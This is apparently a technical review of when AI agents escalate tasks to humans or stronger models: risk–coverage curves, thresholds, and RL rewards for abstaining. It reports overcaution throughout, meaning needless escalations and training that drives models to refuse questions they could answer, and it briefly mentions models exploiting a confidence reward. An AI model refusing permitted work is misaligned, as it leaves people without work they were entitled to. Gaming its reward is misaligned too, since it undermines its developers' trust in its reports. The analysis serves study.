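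The score can also stop working on new kinds of case. In Traub and colleagues' benchmark, with the network's largest output value as the score, AUGRC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.005 on ordinary photographs to 0.068 on artificially corrupted ones. Averaged over coverage, undetected failures rose from about 0.5% of all images to nearly 7%. On a set of tissue images, a score that was almost tied for best among the 13 scores on familiar data became the worst when the data changed, so a comparison on familiar cases may not pick the right score for unfamiliar ones.

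A model update, a new tool or a rewritten prompt can have the same effect on an agent. A new version may report 95% confidence where the old one reported 80%, and the old threshold will then let through work that nobody has tested. The owner should repeat the procedure on fresh tasks after each change. Between changes, the share of tasks the agent keeps can provide an early warning, and the owner can track it without knowing any outcomes. A steady share is limited evidence of safety, because the tasks may have become harder. To detect that, the owner has to keep checking a random sample of the work the agent completes alone.

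## What the curves show for current AI agents

Most published risk–coverage curves describe classifiers. In 2026, several research groups produced curves, or single operating points, for agents that do longer tasks. The most detailed set covers 16 agents doing the same professional task.

### Sixteen agents on clinical audits

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 retrospective clinical audits. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is Scale AI's procedure for working out how much human review an agent needs. In each audit, the agent receives a patient's hospital record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard, and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. The verdict can be yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data,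 or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. A verdict that differs from the reference verdict counts as a failure. An "indeterminate" verdict is an answer that can be right or wrong, so it is not an escalation.

A rule outside the agent sends a finished audit to a clinician if the agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold. The researchers could therefore replay the saved runs at every threshold, but the curves do not show when these agents would ask for help if they made that decision themselves.

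Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. They drew the curves and chose thresholds on the first half, then tested those thresholds on the second. On the first half, the agents' accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 75.7%, and their AUROC from 0.563 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 0.711 for Qwen-3.7-Plus. Every agent's confidence ranked its audits better than chance, but not by much. Measured by the closed-form areas in the last section, the 16 rankings closed between 12% and 43% of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one.

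Among the 16 agents, accuracy barely predicted how well an agent ranked its work. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was −0.12, and Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC despite getting only 66.4% of audits right. With so few agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. AURC was strongly correlated with accuracy (−0.80) because it also reflects how often an agent fails.

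### Two agents with nearly equal accuracy

Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% of the first half right and GPT-5.4 got 72.8%, so they would look about equal on an accuracy leaderboard. Their AURCs were 0.203 and 0.222. For Sonnet 5, a random ranking would give an AURC of 0.275 and a perfect one would give 0.275 + 0.725 · ln 0.725 = 0.042. Ranking by its confidence therefore closed 0.072 of the 0.233 gap, or 31%. For GPT-5.4, it closed 0.050 of 0.231, or 22%.

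Even the better of these rankings leaves many needless escalations. Sonnet 5 was right on 83.7% of the half of cases where it was most confident, so its selective risk at coverage 0.5 was 0.163. Its overall failure rate was 0.275, so the failure rate among escalated cases was 2 × 0.275 − 0.163 = 0.387. Sonnet 5 had therefore already got 61% of the escalated audits right, and GPT-5.4 had got 66% right. Random escalation would make about 73% of escalations needless. A perfect ranking would still make 45% needless, because half the cases go to a human and only about 27% are failures.

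The researchers then asked how much review each agent needs if 76% of all audits must come out right, counting those that a clinician finishes. With coverage c, selective risk r and a reviewer who succeeds with probability h, the reliability of the whole system is

R = c · (1 − r) + (1 − c) · h.

The study used an assumed value of 0.90 for h because no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. It set each model's threshold on the first half of the cases, choosing the one that needed the least review while reaching 81%, which included a five-point safety margin. On the second half, Sonnet 5's threshold sent 29.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4's sent 39.2%.

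The published rates are precise enough to calculate how many failures they represent. The researchers also chose thresholds for targets of 71% and 80%. Together, the thresholds divide each agent's second-half cases into four groups, from least to most confident.

| Cases, least confident first | Sonnet 5: cases | Sonnet 5: failures | GPT-5.4: cases | GPT-5.4: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed at the 71% target | 45 | 29 (64%) | 47 | 19 (40%) |
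| Added at the 76% target | 66 | 21 (32%) | 100 | 46 (46%) |
| Added at the 80% target | 45 | 14 (31%) | 75 | 20 (27%) |
| Kept at all three targets | 219 | 29 (13%) | 153 | 30 (20%) |

At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 escalates 111 audits. It had already got 61 of them right, so 55% of its escalations are needless. GPT-5.4 escalates 147 audits, of which 82 (56%) are needless. It escalates 36 more audits than Sonnet 5 but is still wrong on 22% of those it keeps, compared with 16% for Sonnet 5. The two agents differ most on their least confident cases. Sonnet 5 is usually wrong on these, while GPT-5.4 is wrong on only 40%, which is no higher than its error rate on the next hundred.

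The two agents' accuracy matched less closely on the second half, where Sonnet 5 was right on 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 69.3%. The researchers had picked the pair for its similar accuracy on the first half, and pairs chosen that way tend to match less closely on new cases. The thresholds came from the first half, so the accuracy gap did not affect them. It does explain part of a more dramatic difference on the second half, where Sonnet 5 needs 29.6% review to reach 85% reliability and GPT-5.4, which made more mistakes, needs 59.2%. Sampling error matters too, since an AUROC from 375 cases has a margin of error of about 0.06 and the two agents' values, 0.681 and 0.601, are only 0.08 apart. The pair shows that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review, but it is weaker evidence that Sonnet 5 in particular ranks its work better than GPT-5.4.

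### When the chosen threshold fails

READY accepts a threshold only if a one-sided 95% lower bound on the system's reliability reaches the target on the second half. At the 76% target, 15 of the 16 agents passed. GLM-5.2 failed, although it had looked like the best candidate on the first half, where it had the lowest AURC and tied for the highest accuracy. Because of those results, the procedure chose a threshold that sent only 10.9% of cases to review. On the second half, the system's reliability was 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%, below the target.

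GLM-5.2 would still have failed with perfect reviewers, because raising their success rate from 90% to 100% on a tenth of the cases would add only about one point overall. It failed mainly because its accuracy dropped from 75.7% on the first half to 71.5% on the second. A safety margin of 7.5 points instead of five would have let it pass, with 32.0% of cases going to review, more than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.5 needed. Across 31 targets and 16 agents, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

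Gemini-3.1-Pro passed only by sending every case to a clinician. It gave only five different confidence values across 750 cases, and most of its audits had the highest one. The strictest threshold short of full review sent about a third of the cases to a clinician, and reliability on the first half stayed below 81%. That left only full review, which has a reliability of exactly 90% by assumption.

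An owner could avoid this outcome by breaking ties at random. Gemini-3.1-Pro's threshold would have reached 81% if reviewers were always right, but not if they were right 95% of the time. With reviewers at 90%, it therefore fell short by about two or three points. Also sending about a fifth of the tied cases to review, chosen at random, would have made up the difference, and reviewers would have seen about half the cases instead of all of them. The rejected threshold did reach 83.8% on the second half, but the researchers would have had to use the test cases to choose it on that basis.

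Coarse confidence also makes comparisons at a single target unreliable. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy on the first half, and Qwen-3.7-Plus had the better ranking, yet it sent 61.9% of cases to review while MiniMax-M3 sent 33.9%. Qwen-3.7-Plus had no threshold near the target, so it overshot to 87.4%.

The review shares also depend on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent made a disqualifying process error, sometimes while still reaching the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, AUROC changed by at most 0.032 for any agent, so the rankings were about as good as before. But the review shares changed a great deal. Sonnet 5's rose from 29.6% to 41.6%, GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 46.9%, and those of two other Gemini models from about 38% to 100%.

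### Where models put the threshold

READY sets the threshold from outside, so the agent's own caution does not matter. An agent that decides for itself when to escalate has its own threshold, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured for eight models. In their main tasks, the models made yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

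Each case came with a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, was shown it again, and then either acted on it or escalated to a human. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to see how escalation changed with a known chance of error, separately from the model's estimate of its own ability.

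All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, though for several the rate sometimes went back up. A straight line fitted to each model's results gives its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The thresholds were 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line reaches a 50% escalation rate only beyond an accuracy of 100%, which implies they would escalate most cases even if the rule were never wrong. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

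DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the models the number needed to rank the cases, so these thresholds measure how cautious each model is, not how well it ranks cases. An owner can correct a badly placed threshold by moving it, but can't fix a poor ranking that way.

Another part of the experiment comes closer to testing the ranking. The researchers removed the sentence about accuracy, recorded how often each model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. They took this figure as the model's estimate of its own accuracy, which assumes that a model's own uncertainty affects its escalation rate in the same way as a stated accuracy does. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

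GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some toxic comments. An agent with these errors would rank a mixed queue badly, because it would escalate loans it could judge correctly and handle comments itself that it would get wrong.

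The researchers also tried to move the thresholds by telling models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. They then counted how often the models' decisions matched that policy.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

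Stating the costs barely affected Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini improved with either the cost statement or longer reasoning, and improved most with both. GPT-5-mini's lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning, which may explain why the cost statement helped it by itself.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds one. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data. But the training had taught it only to apply a cost rule, not to estimate its own chance of failing. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the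 arithmetic correctly with that. Its score on two of the datasets fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

### Escalating to a stronger model

In two other studies, an agent hands single steps to a stronger AI model instead of handing the case to a human. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) describes an agent in which a fast decision model called Jev picks the next action from a fixed list and reports its confidence. When the confidence is below a threshold, or the step requires free text, a large language model takes over.

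On 100 simulated tool-use tasks, Jev had an AURC of 0.019, compared with 0.145 for random escalation. A perfect ranking would score about 0.011, so Jev closed 94% of the gap between random and perfect, far more than any agent in READY. With the threshold at 0.5, it kept 251 decisions (69%), and 250 of them were valid. The system succeeded on 95% of the tasks, compared with 88% for the large model alone, which needed more than three times as many calls.

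These figures are not comparable with READY's because each case here is one decision, such as which tool to call next. A low failure rate per decision can add up over a long task. If each decision independently had a 1 in 251 chance of being invalid, a task of 100 decisions would contain at least one invalid decision about a third of the time. The simulated tasks were much shorter, the one invalid decision did no harm, and all 65 tasks that Jev handled without escalating succeeded.

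Jev did worst at deciding whether to call a function, the kind of decision that matters most for escalation. On an outside benchmark of function calls, it was right about this only 52% of the time, though it picked the right function 98.4% of the time. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.7 would let many of them through.

Wu and Lim also ran 60 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of tool-using conversations with a simulated user. A cheap language model that decided when to call a stronger one succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks at about 4 cents each. The version with Jev, the separate decision model, succeeded on 85.0% at about 6 cents each. The difference in success could be due to chance, but these results provide no evidence that Jev helped. Because the cheap model produced no confidence scores, its results can be plotted only as a single operating point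 rather than a risk–coverage curve.

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to estimate the risk at each step that a small language model is heading for failure. If the risk is high enough, a stronger model takes that step. To get training data, the researchers let the small model finish its runs alone and labelled every step of a failed run as a failure. Letting it finish serves the same purpose as a forced attempt, but the labelling also marks harmless steps as failures. The researchers compared the router with several other policies on TextWorld (household tasks described in text) and TerminalBench (engineering tasks at the command line). The results are averages over four small models.

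| Policy | TextWorld: success | TextWorld: steps escalated | TerminalBench: success | TerminalBench: steps escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 64.6% | 0% | 81.1% | 0% |
| Escalate on uncertain wording | 64.6% | 0.0% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 98.4% | 99.9% | 95.0% | 66.0% |
| R2V router | 98.2% | 41.7% | 93.3% | 33.9% |
| Hindsight | 98.6% | 35.4% | 97.8% | 18.4% |
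| Stronger model alone | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% | 100% |

The hand-written rules had a higher success rate than the router on both sets of tasks, but on TextWorld they escalated 99.9% of steps, which amounts to using the stronger model throughout. The hindsight policy, which escalates exactly the steps in runs that the small model failed, escalated only 35.4%. About 65% of the rules' escalations were therefore in runs that the small model would have completed.

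The same subtraction gives a minimum of about 15% for the router's needless escalations on TextWorld and 46% on TerminalBench. The true shares are higher if the router also missed steps in failing runs. All these figures are approximate, because a step taken by the stronger model changes the rest of the run.

Hemadri and colleagues mostly report one operating point per policy, but they also varied how heavily training penalised the router's worst failures. Raising the share of escalated steps from 21% to 27% increased the success rate from 95.3% to 97.8%. Raising it again to 57% added only 0.3 percentage points. An owner who saw only the most cautious setting would not know that about half of its escalations barely improved the success rate.

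### Whole runs and research questions

A second language model can also score a whole agent run. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) computes this score from the probabilities that the second model assigns to the agent's actions. On 149 complete τ²-bench conversations, of which the agent failed 22.8%, the score had an AUROC of 0.679 and an AURC of 0.149. It closed about 40% of the gap between random and perfect ranking, near the top of the range in READY. If an owner escalated the lower-scoring half of the conversations, the agent would fail 13.3% of those it kept and would have failed about 32% of those it handed over. About 68% of the escalations would therefore be needless, compared with 77% under random escalation.

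Deliberately planted errors can make a score look better than it is. *Proxy Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.890 on function-calling data with one corrupted call inserted, but 0.713 on ordinary errors in data from the same source. Evaluators who want to know how a score ranks an agent's own failures should therefore test it on those failures.

Two operating points from different systems do not form a single risk–coverage curve, even if they appear to. *MuninAI* (2026) reports a research assistant that answered 84.4% of a set of questions and got 51.8% of those wrong when the language model worked without its supporting software. With the software, it answered 62.8% and got 10.4% of those wrong. Abstaining more often could not alone have lowered the error rate this much. Out of 100 questions, the model without the software answered about 84 and got about 44 wrong. Even if the 22 fewer questions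 answered with the software had all been among those errors, about 22 errors would remain among the other 62 or so answers, an error rate of about 35%. The software must therefore also have improved the answers themselves.

### Comparisons with difficulty

Most of these results show that a score does better than random escalation, but an agent can achieve that by escalating hard tasks. REFLEX, R2V and *Act or Escalate?* have no baseline that escalates on difficulty alone, and *Proxy Confidence* compares its AURC figures with random abstention. READY includes a related comparison, but it does not use an independent measure of difficulty.

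Another experiment that Wu and Lim ran for REFLEX suggests how much a simple rule could achieve. They gave Jev 1,440 decisions, 240 of each of six types. Jev made 117 errors on decisions about risk, 75 on whether to ask for clarification, 16 on whether a task was complete, and none on the other three types. A policy that used only the decision type, escalating risk decisions first, then clarification, then completion, and choosing at random within each type, would have an AURC of about 0.028. Random escalation would have an AURC of 0.144, so this policy would close 87% of the gap between random escalation and a perfect ranking.

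Jev's AURC of 0.019 comes from different decisions, and the order of the types comes from the results themselves, so the two figures can't be compared exactly. But most of Jev's advantage over random escalation could still come from recognising the kinds of decision it often gets wrong, which a fixed rule could also do.

R2V's router has a similar ambiguity. Its 15 inputs include context length, the number of steps so far and a rough measure of goal length, all of which may reflect difficulty. Its other inputs include the small model's uncertainty and a separate checker's scores for possible actions. Hemadri and colleagues found that removing either group reduced success on TextWorld, but they did not compare the router with one that uses difficulty alone.

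In READY, the comparison policy sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applies the confidence threshold only to the rest. Averaged over all agents and targets, this policy needed slightly fewer reviews than confidence alone (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), although Chatrath and colleagues had expected it to waste reviews. It needed fewer because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite ones. The policy had opposite effects on the two agents with similar accuracy. To reach 85% reliability, Sonnet 5 needed more review with the policy than with confidence alone (34.7% against 29.6%), while GPT-5.4 needed much less (44.3% against 59.2%). For GPT-5.4, whether a verdict was indeterminate gave a good deal of information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not.

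Stated confidence was still somewhat informative within each type of verdict, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.67 when the researchers pooled all the agents. It therefore did more than separate definite verdicts from indeterminate ones, but it could still have been tracking finer differences in difficulty. An evaluator could test this directly with READY's data, because all 16 agents attempted the same 750 cases. The evaluator could build each agent's difficulty-only baseline from the other 15 agents' failures.

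## How rewards for asking change the curve

Training partly determines the threshold at which a model escalates. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a reward for each outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded more than usual. If asking for help is always rewarded but attempting a hard task may not be, the model can learn to ask for help with work it could have done itself.

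### The threshold that a reward implies

Let success earn 1, failure −λ and asking a. An agent that succeeds with probability p earns, on average,

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

by attempting the task. Asking earns more whenever a exceeds this amount, so an agent that maximizes reward asks when

p < (a + λ) / (1 + λ).

The AI asks when its chance of failing exceeds (1 − a)/(1 + λ). Asking earns 1 − a less than succeeding, and failing earns 1 + λ less, so this is the earlier rule, L/W, with the developer's rewards in place of the owner's costs.

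The risk-tracking agent from the 100-task example would have failed 90% of the first 20 tasks it escalates, 40% of the next ten, 20% of the ten after that, and 10% of the other 60. Suppose each task's chance of failure equals the rate for its group, and the agent knows that chance.

| Credit for asking, a | Penalty for failure, λ | Asks when success chance is below | Tasks escalated | Selective risk | Needless escalations |
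|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.11 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 100 | undefined | 70% |

A credit of 0.5 does little harm here. At 0.9, the agent is indifferent between asking and not asking about the last 60 tasks, and any higher credit makes it ask about everything.

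A heavy penalty for failure has the same effect as a large reward for asking. In the *Honesty over Accuracy* experiment, penalties of 1 and 10 imply thresholds of 50% and 91%. In both cases, the share of declined problems that the sibling model trained without a penalty could solve was below the threshold, so even the most cautious model may have been behaving as its reward encouraged.

In a task with many steps, the agent can compare the credit with its chance of success given the work so far. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small probe to estimate that chance from a language model's internal state, and stopped the model when the estimate fell below the credit. Phi-3 solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems when it had to finish every one. With this stopping rule, at coverage 0.1, it was right on 64% of those it finished, compared with 34% under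 other stopping rules. Changing the credit moved the system along its trade-off between accuracy and abstention without changing Phi-3.

### A moved point or a damaged ranking

Every row of the table with a defined risk lies on the same risk–coverage curve. The credit determines where the agent stops on that curve but doesn't affect the order in which it would give up tasks. If an agent asks too often because the credit is too high, the developer can retrain it with a lower one. If the agent also produces a score, the owner can move the threshold instead.

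Training can also leave an agent with a worse ranking. Suppose it learns only that hard tasks fail more often, and so becomes the offloading agent. At coverage 0.80 its selective risk is 0.25 instead of 0.15, and no value of a will remove the difference. A lower credit makes it ask less often, but still about the wrong tasks. It needs a training signal that depends on whether it would have failed each task, or a separate score that does. A correct threshold does not replace either one, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found when their fine-tuned model applied the cost rule to accuracy figures it had made up.

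An evaluator can find out which problem an agent has by running forced attempts on the same tasks before and after training and drawing both curves. If the curves match and only the operating point has moved, the credit for asking is the likely cause. Training usually changes the base failure rate too, which shifts the whole curve, so the evaluator should also compare AUROC, which doesn't depend on that rate.

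Real training shows some of both effects. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions that take several Wikipedia searches. The agents first learned to search from a stronger model's examples, and then earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed credit for refusing. The last column below estimates needless refusals by comparing each agent's correct answers with those of the agent that got no credit for refusing.

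| Credit for refusing | Coverage | Selective risk | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.44 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 29% |

More credit lowers both coverage and risk, as the derivation predicts, but the learned thresholds don't match the rewards. With a credit of 0.2, the agent should refuse only questions it has less than a 20% chance of getting right, yet it would have got about 27% of its refused questions right. With a credit of 0.8, it should have refused far more than it did. The agents were trained separately, so part of the difference between them may come from ability.

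### How refusal can spread to every question

The derivation describes an agent that already maximizes reward. A model in training moves towards higher reward in small steps, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions those steps lead to always abstaining. The paper's reward rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

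Let u be the probability that the model answers a question, and v the internal quantity that controls it, with u = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Each training step pushes v in proportion to

u(1 − u) · [(1 + λ)p − λ].

The bracket is positive for questions worth answering and negative for the rest. If every question had its own v, each v would move in the right direction and the model would end up close to the correct threshold. But the model uses much of the same machinery for every question, so training on one question also changes v for the others.

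In the main experiment, λ was 4.5, which implies a threshold of 82%. The model got four-fifths of the training questions right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest at least 90% of the time. If we take 25% and 95% as typical, the average reward for answering is about −3.1 on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one. Weighted by their shares of the training questions, the hard questions contribute −2.5 and the easy ones +0.15, so the shared part of v falls and the model stops answering easy questions too.

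Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. The penalty's effect on v contains the same factor as the reward's, u(1 − u). That factor is about 0.01 when the model answers one question in a hundred, and 0.0001 when it answers one in ten thousand. Both effects shrink as the model answers less often, so it stays near total refusal for a long time despite the penalty.

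With these numbers, answering everything earns about −2.4 per question and refusing everything earns 0, so the average reward in the training log climbs steadily while coverage collapses. A model that answered only the easy questions would earn about +0.15, which is hard to distinguish from 0 on the same chart. A developer who logs coverage on questions the model is known to get right would notice the collapse at once.

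In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse occurs only when answering every question loses reward on average, the questions share a mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and the model can abstain during training.

### What group normalization does to the penalty

Many developers train with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can erase the penalty the developer chose.

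In a group of eight responses with seven refusals and one answer, a correct answer earns 1, and its normalized reward is √7, about 2.65. If λ is 9, a wrong answer earns −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so the normalized reward is −2.65, the same as with a penalty of 1. When answers are this rare, the model trains as if λ were 1, and the threshold becomes 50% whatever the developer intended.

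With λ at 4.5, training discourages answers to questions with a success chance between 50% and 82% while answers are common, and encourages them once answers are rare. The answer rate settles at roughly one in G, where G is the group size. An owner who raises the penalty to reduce selective risk may therefore see no change on these questions. Subtracting the average without dividing keeps the chosen penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

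The same arithmetic may explain a result from Zhang and colleagues. They also trained search agents from scratch, without the examples from a stronger model, and a credit of 0.05 for refusing led to 99.9% refusals. An otherwise identical agent with no credit got 49% of the questions right, so refusing everything earned about a tenth of what answering would have. With that credit, an agent should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%. But an untrained agent rarely finds the right answer, and once right answers are scarce, normalization pushes it to refuse any question it has less than an even chance of getting right.

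### Questions the models could still answer

Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions, using a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model usually got right. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer one of these questions fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps.

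When the researchers forced the model to answer each easy question 256 times, it averaged 94% to 97% correct throughout training, so nearly all its refusals on these questions were needless. In a paired run, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering 51% of its answerable questions when it had the option to refuse. Its answer rate also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near one in ten thousand for about 6,000 more steps. By the end, its median answer rate was back at 100%, but the average was only 65%, so it still refused many questions it could answer.

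These tests measured coverage and forced accuracy, not how the model ranked the questions. A downward shift shared by all questions could leave their order intact, in which case the curve would stay the same and only the operating point would be wrong. But lowering the penalty afterwards would do little, because the reward was no longer changing the smaller model by the end of its training. A developer would do better to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the mix of questions or the way the model abstains.

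Che and colleagues built their training mixture so that a model would lose reward by answering everything, and they made refusal a single choice at the start of each response. They did not test refusals in free-form text or model families other than Qwen2.5. It is not unusual for wrong answers to outweigh correct ones. They note that when AA-Omniscience, a hard factual benchmark, launched in 2025 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

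### Where the simple reward has worked

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this kind of reward in *TruthRL*, giving 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and saw no collapse. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, training lowered the coverage of Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents from 0.92 to 0.76 and its selective risk from 0.47 to 0.26. A copy trained with abstentions scored as errors answered nearly everything and got 60.3% of all questions right, against 56.6% for the abstaining model. If the copy's accuracy is a fair estimate of how the abstaining model would do when forced to answer, only about 15% of the abstentions were on questions it would have got right.

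Che and colleagues offer two reasons why this does not contradict their theory. The penalty was already 1, so normalization could not change it, and the training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose reward. The second reason fits the runs without retrieved documents less well. In those runs, the copy that answered everything got only 42.8% right and lost 0.14 per question, yet the abstaining model still answered 55%. That loss was small compared with the 2.4 in their mixture, so the incentive to refuse may have been too weak to matter.

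The same reward can also lead to very different operating points. Wei and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with the same reward on different questions, and it abstained on 83%.

### Credit that varies by question

Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the start of training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining gets an above-average reward in every such group, so training reinforces it before the model has found many correct answers. With the smallest batches they tried, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

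The KARL method bases the reward for abstaining on whether any response in the group is correct. Abstaining earns +1 if none is correct and −1, the same as a wrong answer, otherwise. In a first stage, half the training questions reward only correct answers, so that the model improves before it learns to abstain. The group size affects which questions count as solvable. With groups of eight, a question the model gets right one time in ten would count as solvable in 57% of groups.

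On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B reached a coverage of 0.59 and a selective risk of 0.28 with KARL, compared with 0.46 and 0.25 with the fixed reward. The additional answers were wrong 40% of the time. Judging by a copy that always answered, the fixed-reward model would have been wrong on about 60% of the questions it declined, so KARL did better than answering a random selection of them. But a lower threshold on the fixed-reward model might have done as well, and one operating point per method is not enough to tell whether the curve improved. For Qwen2.5-7B, the additional answers were wrong 57% of the time. At a penalty of 1, they lower the total score, even though the researchers' own reliability score nearly doubled.

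Two other methods tie the credit to the model's measured failure rate on each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 − 2p̂ to the normalized reward for abstaining, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct. This adjustment is positive when p̂ is below one half and negative when it is above. One half is already the threshold under the fixed reward, so the adjustment strengthens the incentive on each side without moving the threshold.

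They make the adjustment after normalization to avoid weakening the signal for a rare success. Suppose a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, so that p̂ is 0.25. Under the fixed reward, the correct answer has a normalized reward of 1.89. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 before normalization would raise the group's average and reduce that figure to 1.26.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. It had a better abstention score than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good 36% of the time. Each result comes from one training run. Reducing the adjustment to 0.3 of its size made abstention and accuracy collapse, which suggests the training is unstable.

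Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, has stronger support. Before training, they measure the model's success rate p on each question, then set the credit for refusing to 1 − p^γ. The exponent γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. A further correction lowers the credit when the agent refuses more than expected. Without that correction, and if p stays the same, an agent that maximizes reward refuses when p < 1 − p^γ. The threshold for p is 50% when γ = 1 and about 25% when γ = 0.2.

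With γ at 0.2, the agent that had learned from examples reached coverage 0.81 and a selective risk of 0.34. Both figures are better than with the fixed credit of 0.2, and by the same estimate as before, about 12% of its refusals were needless, down from 27%. Among these methods, this is the best evidence of an improved curve, although better searching could explain part of the gain. With γ at 1, about 25% of refusals were needless, little better than under a fixed credit. Agents trained from scratch with AWA-RL also avoided the collapse, refusing 25% of questions when γ was 0.2.

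Because p comes from the model's own attempts, the credit depends on the model's failure risk rather than on how hard people find the question. But p is an average for the question, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular run is going badly. Measuring p also takes an extra pass over the training set. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

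Che and colleagues' remedy removes abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest at c = p. The owner applies a threshold to c only after training. During training the model cannot refuse and gets no credit for asking, so it cannot drift towards refusal because that credit was set too high.

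Without the bonus α for being correct, training would reward a model for getting worse at hard questions. A model that succeeds 40% of the time and reports this honestly would earn 0.76 per question, while one that succeeds 10% of the time and reports that honestly would earn 0.91. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 removes this incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already combined a reward for correctness with the Brier score. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus can vary with confidence, and found models exploiting the confidence part on practical datasets.

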